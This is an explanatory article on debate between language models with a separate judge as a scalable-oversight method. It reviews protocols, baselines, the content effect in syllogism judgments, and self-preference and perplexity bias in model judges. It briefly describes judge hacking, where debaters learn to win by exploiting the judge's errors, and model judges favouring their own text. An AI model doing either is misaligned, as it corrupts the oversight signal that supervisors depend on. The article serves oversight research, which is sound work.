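# Language-model debates with a separate judge: can a judge reward sound argument over plausible wording?

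## How a debate with a separate judge works

In a judged debate, language models called debaters argue opposing sides of a question, and a separate judge, who wrote none of the arguments, gives the verdict. The judge can be a person, another language model or a program. Researchers use judged debates to get a better answer to a single question and to produce a reward signal for training the debaters. The training use comes from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

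"Debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a question in turn and settle it by majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish these methods from judged debates because participants in a judged debate address a third party who has to decide.

A language model composes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence is not always true. Part of the appeal of a separate judge is that a judge who did not compose the text might attend to the reasons instead of the wording. A test of whether judges do this has to distinguish how plausible a text sounds, how well a side argued, and which answer is true.

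### Roles, turns and verdicts

In the common form of debate, used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a question has two candidate answers and each debater defends one. Both debaters receive nearly identical instructions, which include the rules, the answer to defend and the transcript so far. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains that the debaters are usually the same model prompted to take opposite sides, so neither side wins merely by being the stronger model.

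If the experimenter assigns the answers, one debater always has to defend a wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried "open" debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other takes the opposite. In Elasky and colleagues' version, a proposer gives an answer and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels that one answer right or wrong.

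Turns can be simultaneous or sequential. In a simultaneous round, both debaters write at once and see only the earlier rounds. In a sequential round, the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before writing, so in the last round the second speaker can rebut an argument that the first speaker can no longer defend. Kenton and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still avoided sequential turns, citing earlier evidence that they can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

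Debates typically run for three rounds. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round, for a transcript of at most 900 words. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn to hold the attention of human judges. It is unclear whether the extra rounds help, since judge accuracy did not change significantly when Kenton and colleagues cut the number from three to one.

The judge normally sees the question, the candidate answers and the arguments, but not the private reasoning debaters may write before speaking. In a hidden-information debate, the debaters also have evidence that the judge can't read, such as a long story, so the judge depends on the passages they quote. In other debates, the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. Some versions let the judge question the debaters between rounds.

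A verdict can be a plain choice or a degree of confidence. In an example from the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge is 75% confident in answer A, so debater A earns a small reward and debater B a small penalty. With a model as judge, the Anthropic researchers used the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers as the reward. They also wanted debates to be able to end undecided when neither side has made its case. Model judges tend to prefer longer text and one position on the page, so Khan and colleagues capped the length and had the judge read every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

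### What researchers compare a debate with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The first baseline is direct judging, in which the judge decides without hearing any argument. It shows what the judge already knew, including answers a model judge may have seen in its training data. Carro and colleagues make the same comparison by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

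The second is consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer. The judge can usually question the consultant. Experimenters run each question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other, so a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Open consultancy avoids this problem by letting the consultant argue for the answer it prefers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a simpler condition called "propaganda", in which one model makes one argument and the judge decides without asking questions.

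A gain over consultancy suggests that having an opponent helps, while a gain over direct judging suggests that hearing the arguments helps at all. Debate can do better than consultancy without doing better than direct judging if a lone consultant misleads a judge who would have done well unaided.

### One question from start to finish

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) describes an early debate loop and tests it on tasks including 200 arithmetic questions whose obvious answer is often wrong. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s, and the task is to find her average speed for the whole walk.

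The plausible answer is 2 m/s, halfway between the two speeds. The correct answer is 1.5 m/s. Average speed is total distance divided by total time, so if the path is *d* metres long, Alice covers 2*d* metres. She needs *d*/1 seconds to go up and *d*/3 seconds to come down:

average speed = 2*d* / (*d* + *d*/3) = 2*d* / (4*d*/3) = 1.5 m/s

The length of the path cancels out. On a path of 3 metres, she takes 3 seconds up and 1 second down, so she covers 6 metres in 4 seconds. Her average speed is below the midpoint of the two speeds because she spends three quarters of her time at the slower one.

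In the published debate, the affirmative side opened by averaging the two speeds, (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 m/s. The negative side objected that nobody can work out the average speed because the problem gives no distance. This objection is half right, since the affirmative side's shortcut does fail, but the distance is not needed. The debate then turned to the definition of average speed and the fact that the path is equally long in both directions. From there, the negative side called the distance *d* and derived 1.5 m/s. The judge repeated the calculation and found for the negative side.

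A good judge would check whether average speed means total distance over total time, whether the two legs are equally long, whether each leg's time is right, and whether *d* drops out (trying one or two values would show this). The judge would also notice that the shortcut would have worked, giving 2 m/s, if Alice had walked for equal *times* at the two speeds. But a judge who sided with whoever objected first would have reached the same verdict, so one correct verdict is very little evidence of how the judge reached it.

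### Three questions to put to a judge

The judge's task in the hill debate was to decide which answer was correct. Khan and colleagues gave their judges the same task, which is useful because researchers can score the verdicts against a known answer.

A judge may instead have to say which side argued better. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) studies questions on which people have reached no consensus. Two instances of a model debate, and a third decides whether one stance is superior or the debate is a tie, with no correct answer to compare the verdict to. When a question does have a correct answer, the judge need not favor the answer of the side that argued better. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker imagines a judge who thinks debater A did "a much better job" but stays at 50-50 because A has not given fully satisfactory evidence.

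The third possible question is whether a particular argument is valid. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, give the usual definition: an argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are. A valid argument whose premises are also true is sound. A valid argument can have an absurd premise, as in their example: President Biden is a cat, all cats like fish, therefore President Biden likes fish.

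These questions have different answers in the hill puzzle. Suppose one side argues that the average speed of a walk is the mean of the speeds on its two legs, that the speeds are 1 and 3 m/s, and that the average is therefore 2 m/s. This argument is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. The other side argues that the problem gives no distance and that the average is therefore 1.5 m/s. This conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. A judge assessing whether the conclusion is true should prefer the second side, while one assessing whether the argument is valid should prefer the first.

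### What counts as arguing well

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) sorts argument quality into three dimensions. Researchers adopt this taxonomy more often than any other, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025). In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), language models compare pairs of arguments on the same three dimensions.

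- Logical quality, or cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the argumentation persuades its audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and arrangement all contribute.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections one can anticipate.

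An argument can be cogent without being deductively valid. Ivanova and Gubelmann give the example of an orange with an "organic" sticker. The sticker is a good reason to think that the grower farmed organically, even though someone may have stuck it on the wrong orange.

Experts have trouble scoring the dimensions separately, even though they are defined as distinct. When three annotators scored 304 short texts from debate websites, their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Cogent arguments may in fact persuade people, or annotators who like an argument may score it higher on every dimension. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The annotators also disagreed with each other, and all three gave the same score to between 17% and 45% of the texts, depending on the dimension. So anyone judging who argued better is using a standard that careful people apply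 differently.

Only one of the 304 texts earned the top majority score for rebutting counterarguments. A debate should have an advantage over a lone essay here, because its transcript contains the other side. Ivanova and Gubelmann argue that nobody can assess an argument dialectically without seeing how it engages the other side.

### The hypothesis, link by link

"Lexical plausibility bias" could describe the error that a separate judge could correct, but it is not an established technical term. The closest measured effects are the content effect, in which a conclusion's plausibility influences judgments of an argument's validity, and a preference for text with low perplexity, meaning wording to which a model assigns high probability. In a related measure from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, human annotators counted translations that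 defied common sense, such as "eat up an enemy division" for a Chinese sentence about destroying the division.

The hope that a separate judge will correct such errors rests on five claims, and each can fail on its own.

1. *A generator favours likely text.* This matters less where the likely answer is also the correct one, since the judge then has nothing to correct.
2. *An opponent has reason to expose flaws*, because its instructions or its reward make winning depend on it. It may still be unable to find them, above all if it is a copy of the model that made the mistake.
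3. *A judge who wrote neither side can weigh the arguments.* The judge may hold the same false belief as the losing side, or may, as Elasky and colleagues observed in some model judges, summarise a critic's objection as if it were testimony and never check it.
4. *The verdict follows argument quality.* It may follow position or length instead, and a debater can learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking.
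5. *Argument quality follows truth.* The simplest argument for the right answer may be too complex for the judge to follow, while the wrong answer has a short and attractive one.

Judge accuracy depends on every step of the process, so a poor result does not show which step failed. Khan and colleagues therefore also measure win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Win rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, and it measures only persuasion. Comparing win rates for debaters on the correct and incorrect sides shows whether the truth was easier to defend before that judge.

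### How separate the judge is

The least separate judge is the same model as the debaters with a new prompt, as in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. Using a new instance helps somewhat because it hasn't already given an answer, and a model asked to reflect on its own answer often just confirms it. But the new instance has the same training as the debaters, so the same things sound likely to it.

A judge that is a different model from the debaters has also been trained differently, though the degree of difference varies. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated the debater GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower than its abilities would suggest. They speculated that judges may prefer text from their own model family.

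Human judges share neither weights nor training with the debaters, but they already hold beliefs before the debate begins. They may also have blind spots that no amount of practice removes. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* leaves that question open for lack of evidence.

A program or formal procedure, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, is the furthest removed, because familiar wording does not influence it. It can only check what somebody has put into formal terms. For Alice's walk, a program can confirm that 2*d* / (4*d*/3) equals 1.5, but a person or a model has to decide whether this formula fits the question. Programs often have a different role in debate experiments. In the code and logic tasks of Elasky and colleagues, they establish the correct label, which the researchers use to score a judge that is itself a language model.

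A separate judge can still be a poor one. Many experiments deliberately use a weak judge, less capable than the debaters at the task under debate, to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tried, a small model named Gemma7B, was separate from the Gemini debaters, but on questions without hidden evidence it did better answering alone than after reading their debate.

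## Evidence that language models confuse plausible with sound

A judge that wrote neither side of a debate can still favour the side that sounds more plausible. To measure how often a language model does this, researchers need arguments whose quality nobody disputes and whose plausibility they can change. Deductive arguments meet both requirements because their validity depends only on their form, so a researcher can keep the form and change the subject matter until the conclusion is absurd.

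### Syllogisms about dogs and cats

People often accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and psychologists have tested for this since at least 1983. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten language models for the same tendency in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*.

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories with "all", "some", "no" or "some ... not". Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, only 27 lead to a valid conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues assembled 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 pairs, using ten sets of nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions are plausible, which in this experiment means true in the real world, and half are false.

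The table gives one example of each kind, with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

| Kind | Example | Correct when answering at once | Correct after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 98.67% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.92% | 93.10% |
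| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.50% | 86.64% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.04% | 100% |

The invalid argument with a true conclusion is the easiest to misjudge. Its premises are that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats, and its conclusion is that some dogs are canines. If we replace "canines" with "sparrows", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes "some dogs are sparrows", which is false, so the form is invalid.

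The content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy:

content effect = ½ [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

The content effect would be 1 for a model that judged validity only by whether the conclusion was true, because it would get 100% on two kinds of argument and 0% on the other two. It would be 0 if the model's accuracy didn't depend on plausibility. For Qwen2.5-32B answering immediately, the differences are 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 points and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points. They average 34.81 points, which is a content effect of 0.348.

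The model rejected about four in ten valid arguments with false conclusions and accepted about a third of invalid arguments with true conclusions. Its overall accuracy was still 82%, because it was nearly perfect on valid arguments with true conclusions and invalid arguments with false ones.

Written reasoning greatly reduced the bias. When Bertolazzi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to think step by step before answering, its content effect fell to 0.096. Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to produce long reasoning, fell from 0.213 to 0.014 (0.017 in the paper's fuller table). Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Qwen3-32B did not improve, but its content effect was already low without reasoning, at 0.063.

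Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B accepted only 9% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions but rejected 39% of the valid arguments with false ones, a difference hidden by the average. A judge with these error rates would seldom accept a bad argument because its conclusion was familiar. It would more often reject a good argument for a surprising claim, the kind of argument a debate is supposed to help.

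### Two directions inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model gave its answer. They averaged the activations for the arguments the model called valid, then subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a vector that points from "invalid" towards "valid" in the space of activations. In a separate task, the models labelled single statements true or false, which gave a second vector pointing from "false" towards "true".

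To test whether the vectors affected the model's answers, the researchers added or subtracted them as the model ran, a technique called steering. Steering in the early layers had almost no effect, but steering in the late layers flipped nearly every answer.

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models the researchers examined most closely. As controls, the researchers built vectors for whether a request is harmful and for whether one category contains another, the latter using the same vocabulary as the syllogisms. The cosine similarity between these control vectors and the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

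Adding the truth vector while the model was judging validity flipped its verdicts on validity, and adding the validity vector while it was judging truth flipped its verdicts on truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this happened in more than three quarters of cases. Content effects tended to be larger in models and prompts whose truth and validity vectors were more similar.

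This is better evidence than a correlation between answers, because the researchers intervened on one judgment and the other changed. The late layers might still hold a general signal of approval that both "valid" and "true" express. The control with harmless requests makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiment also doesn't explain why the two judgments overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues guess that valid arguments in the training text nearly always have true premises, so models are rarely trained on examples of one property without the other, but they did not test this.

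Written reasoning reduced the content effect without making the vectors any less similar. Reasoning apparently compensates for the overlap, so the bias may return whenever the model answers without it. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. It mostly answered straight away under two of three wordings of the instruction to reason, and its content effect averaged 0.226 across all three, compared with 0.147 under the wording it followed.

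Steering can also reduce the bias directly. The researchers took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy barely changed. Steering a judge this way requires access to its internals, which rules out most commercial models.

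### Familiar wording

Debaters don't write in syllogisms, and few of their arguments are simply valid or invalid. For ordinary prose, researchers have instead measured whether model judges prefer wording that is familiar to them. They use perplexity, which is calculated from the probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, and it gets closer to 1 as the passage becomes more predictable.

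Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a related bias, the tendency of a model judge to prefer its own text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges.

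The judges didn't know who had written what, so Wataoka and colleagues suspected that they were favouring familiar text. They sorted pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first reply. People also favoured low-perplexity text to some extent, but four of the six judges in this comparison favoured it more strongly. At equal perplexity, most judges treated their own replies and other models' replies about the same.

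Perplexity might therefore explain self-preference entirely, with a model favoring its own text only because that text is the most predictable to it. But the researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they could not obtain its perplexities. They also point out that text with high perplexity may deal with subjects the judge does not understand well, so a low score could reflect poor understanding as much as a preference for fluent wording.

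Three papers from 2026 complicate this account. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question how much self-preference there is to explain. When a model gets a maths problem wrong and then picks its own answer over a correct one, earlier studies count this as self-preference. But a model that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and may be more or less guessing.

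The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, and only the extra support the judge gives its own answer counts as self-preference. On one set of maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6%, 5 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1%, 20 points more than it gave other models', though on only 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

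This correction matters a good deal for debate experiments with weak judges, because wrong verdicts that come only from uncertainty may look like a preference for something in the text.

The remaining self-preference is not negligible, however. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that decide whether a text meets each criterion in a rubric. A program could check some of the criteria, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test, which left no room for differences of taste. Where code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time, and the ratio is probably so high partly because it seldom made this mistake about unrelated models' code. When the code was split into four groups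 by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest.

Pombal and colleagues then tested the perplexity explanation on nine judges whose internals they could inspect. If perplexity fully explained the bias, a judge would favour its own text no more than other text with the same perplexity, and the ratio would be 1. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for code, which contradicts the explanation, and 1.03 for medical advice, which is close to what it predicts. The other quarters provide little evidence because a judge's own text rarely has high perplexity. Whether a judge could recognise its own text made a clearer difference. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for texts that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not.

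In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. They asked judges to choose between an answer in English and an answer in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was also in English. Models have seen more English than any other language, so perplexity is an obvious possible explanation.

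A short textbook answer can have high perplexity for a model merely because the model would phrase it differently, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the content. For the judge they report in detail, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounts for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. Adding the language to the statistical model explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. The researchers warn that noise in their perplexity measure could make perplexity's share look too small.

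Model judges seem to favor familiar wording, but it is one of several influences on their decisions, and its strength depends on the judge and the task.

### Position and length

Model judges show position bias, a preference for text in one position on the page, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer text. Khan and colleagues countered position bias by showing the judge the answers in both orders, but the two verdicts can conflict. Wataoka and colleagues averaged the two scores, while Pombal and colleagues declared a tie if the judge picked different winners.

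Swapping the order of the texts does not reduce verbosity bias, because each text keeps its length. Even under a length cap, a debater rewarded for winning may learn to write up to the limit. Length may also worsen other biases. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with text length on two of their three benchmarks, perhaps because longer answers are harder to check.

### Do models evaluate at all?

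All these biases are consistent with a judge that assesses arguments imperfectly. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, raise the more basic doubt that surface plausibility may take the place of verification. They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia", a word they coined. Their study compared six language models with expert ratings and human evaluators on judging the credibility of news outlets. According to the significance statement, reprinted in MindBlog's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025), the models often matched the experts but "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors". The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, says only that such associations "could influence" evaluations.

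Retellings state the claim more strongly than the original. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, an announcement from Sapienza University, where much of the team works, presents it as established that models rely on lexical associations and lack critical reasoning. In Scientific American, one of the researchers writes, "Where a human evaluates, a model predicts." Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) generalize this in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that models do not evaluate at all.

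The evidence behind the original claim includes *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an early version of the news study. Loru and colleagues gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess outlets on criteria such as transparency and editorial standards. The models flagged 85 to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did worse on the outlets it rates reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of them unreliable. All three models also misclassified reliable outlets far more often when the outlets leaned right than when they were centrist or left-leaning.

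Loru and colleagues asked each model for keywords explaining its rating, including the words from the homepage that had been decisive. For unreliable outlets, the models gave reasons such as "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" and quoted words such as "trump" and "deep state" from the pages. A small set of words recurred often, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on a core of linguistic markers.

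These results support the cautious claim. The political asymmetry in particular is what one would expect from a judge that treats certain vocabulary as a sign of unreliability. The keywords are weaker evidence than they look, because a model asked to justify a rating in keywords will produce some, and they may not describe how it reached the rating. The models were also given only a homepage, which seldom shows whether an outlet corrects its errors, so even a careful reader would have had to rely on tone and wording. A more decisive test would change a page's vocabulary without changing its reliability and see whether the rating changed.

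After written reasoning, Qwen3-14B correctly judged more than 92% of the valid syllogisms with false conclusions. It would have failed nearly all of them if it merely matched conclusions to what is usually accepted as true. This fits badly with the claim that models do not evaluate arguments at all. A defender of that claim could reply that syllogisms are a textbook exercise and the model has learned the patterns of the 64 types. That may be true, but judging validity consists of telling valid patterns from invalid ones, whatever the conclusion. The model's verdict still depends on the argument's form, although the model reaches it by predicting tokens.

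Even the cautious claim, if true, gives debate designers reason to worry. Unlike news outlets, which don't write their homepages to suit a particular model's associations, debaters write for a particular judge. If that judge treats a measured tone as a sign of reliability, both sides can adopt one.

### What a judge may share with the debaters

Using a different model as judge removes some of these problems but not others. Debaters are usually copies of one model, so a judge's bias toward that model's style should help both sides about equally. The content effect doesn't cancel out, because the two sides defend different conclusions and one is normally more plausible. The debater assigned the less plausible answer probably also has to write sentences to which any similar model assigns lower probability.

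A judge from another family may have the same weakness. All ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, from three families, showed a content effect when they answered immediately. Pombal and colleagues compared judges from five families on criteria that every model's output had failed, so any verdict of "pass" was a mistake. The judges made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among the five still helped, lowering the ratio for GPT-5's own code from about 20 to about 4. Human judges may not avoid the weakness either, since the content effect was first found in people.

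Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is easy and works on syllogisms, but it has helped less with self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced self-preference for some judges and increased it for others, notably the Qwen models. Self-preference did not fall when Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. This may be because a syllogism can be solved by a procedure that gives the right answer if followed. A model choosing the better of two replies has no such procedure, so its reasoning can lead to whichever reply it already preferred. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the remaining effect on syllogisms could be smaller in the largest reasoning models than their figures suggest.

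Debates also differ from syllogisms because plausibility is sometimes legitimate evidence in a debate. A judge deciding whether an answer is true should give less weight to an argument that starts from "all canines are cats". A strange conclusion can count against the premises, but it is a mistake to count it against the inference too. A judge's instructions could separate these judgments by asking first whether the conclusion follows from the premises and then whether the premises are believable.

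## A debate loop for answering questions

Tian Liang and colleagues built the system behind the debate about Alice's walk and described it in 2023 in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted an alternative to self-reflection, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. In their view, once a model is confident of an answer, it stops producing new ideas even if the answer is wrong, a problem they called "degeneration of thought".

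In one of their examples, circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it is back where it started. How many times does A turn? The correct answer is 4. If A has radius *r*, its centre is 4*r* from the centre of B and travels 2π × 4*r* = 8π*r*, and a rolling circle turns once for every 2π*r* that its centre travels. The model gave the plausible but wrong answer of 3, which is the ratio of B's circumference to A's. When it reflected on this answer, it wrote that it had used the right formula and calculated correctly, and it kept the 3.

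Liang and colleagues also had models debate or reflect for five rounds and marked by hand whether each round disagreed with the one before. Models that reflected on their own answers seldom disagreed with themselves. The debaters disagreed more, but they were instructed to, so this alone doesn't show that they were thinking better.

### How well models correct themselves

Other evidence supported the complaint about self-reflection, though it did not quite support the diagnosis. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside information. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's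 accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues applied the same rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%.

On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably tell whether their own reasoning is right, which would explain why they abandon correct answers as well as why they keep wrong ones. An opponent can supply an alternative to a wrong answer, but someone still has to recognise which of the two is better.

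Newer models are better at correcting themselves. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), self-correction in isolation raised the accuracy of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, from 24.7% to 48.3% on harder arithmetic problems. When copies of the model debated instead, accuracy was 20.7%.

### The loop, step by step

The system has two debaters and a judge, normally three instances of the same model.

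1. Both debaters receive the question and an instruction that they need not fully agree with each other, since the aim is to find the correct answer.
2. The affirmative side gives an answer and its reasons.
3. The negative side reads this. Its prompt says that it disagrees with the affirmative side and asks for its reasons and its own answer.
4. The judge reads the whole debate so far and decides whether it has produced a correct solution. If so, the debate ends there. If not, the debaters go another round, with everything said so far in front of them.
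5. If three rounds pass without a decision, the judge has to extract an answer from the transcript anyway.

The affirmative side gives its own answer rather than an assigned one, and the negative side has to disagree, whether or not that answer is correct.

In the translation experiment, the judge chose when to stop each debate, and most ended after one round. When Liang and colleagues instead forced the judge to extract an answer after a fixed number of rounds, the translations scored best after the first round and worse after later ones, but never as well as when the judge chose when to stop.

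The debate over "eat up an enemy division" took two rounds. The affirmative side defended this literal translation, and the negative side proposed "eliminate an enemy division". At first the judge considered both translations valid and preferred neither. The affirmative side then objected that "eliminate" loses the sense of devouring, and the negative side replied that in a military context the Chinese verb usually describes complete destruction. The judge chose "eliminate". It was instructed to pick the correct answer, but it justified its choice by calling the negative side's argument more convincing, which in this case was also the argument for the correct translation.

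How strongly the debaters disagree also affects the result. Liang and colleagues tried four instructions, from full consensus to disagreement on every point, and found that moderate disagreement produced better translations than either extreme. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) tested the same system on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and a prompt asking for 90% agreement improved its performance by about 15%.

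### Results on questions with a tempting wrong answer

The arithmetic test has 200 puzzles like the ones about the hill and the circles. The translation test uses Chinese sentences whose obvious English translation is wrong. Three professional translators scored the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives their scores for the 200 sentences that contain an ambiguous word.

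| Method | Puzzles solved | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 26.0% | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 28.0% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, self-reflection | 27.5% | 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5, repeated sampling | 29.5% | 3.16 |
| GPT-3.5, debate with a judge | 37.0% | 3.78 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 51.0% | 3.41 |

Repeated sampling means taking a majority vote for the puzzles and, for the translations, having a separate quality-scoring program pick the best of four attempts. Debate solved 74 puzzles, while majority voting solved 59. With debate, GPT-3.5 produced better translations than GPT-4, a much stronger model, though the gain was smaller on sentences with ambiguous grammar. Debate still produced translations that defied common sense 24.8% of the time, down from 29.0% with self-reflection.

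These are good results on questions where plausible wording misleads, but the tests suit the method. GPT-3.5 got about three quarters of the puzzles wrong when it answered directly, so an opponent told to disagree would usually have been right to do so. Liang and colleagues also reported gains on more ordinary tests, such as a score of 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 70.2% for step-by-step reasoning. Debate generated 2.46 times as much text as step-by-step reasoning, and self-reflection 1.83 times as much. This comparison leaves out the majority vote, so debate may have generated more text than the vote it beat.

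### Whether the judge is fair

Liang and colleagues suspected that a judge favours a debater that is the same model as itself. They counted the winners of 200 debates for each combination of models.

| Judge | Affirmative | Negative | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
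| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred the GPT-4 debater whichever side that debater argued. But GPT-4 was also the better debater, and a fair judge would have picked it more often for that reason alone. The counts don't show which verdicts were correct. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same mixed debates would have helped to separate self-preference from debating skill. Later evidence from rubric-based judging makes self-preference plausible, but these counts don't establish it. The researchers advise using one model for all three roles, or a judge that differs from both debaters.

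When all three roles used the same model, the negative side won more often. Liang and colleagues think this is because the affirmative side tends to make the first mistake and the negative side corrects it. The negative side also speaks last in every round, which could also help it win.

The choice of debaters mattered more than the choice of judge, because a judge can do little if neither side offers a good translation. With GPT-3.5 in every role, the translations scored 3.69. Replacing only the judge with Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, lowered the score to 3.47. Replacing only the debaters lowered it to 3.25.

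### Models that exchange answers and vote

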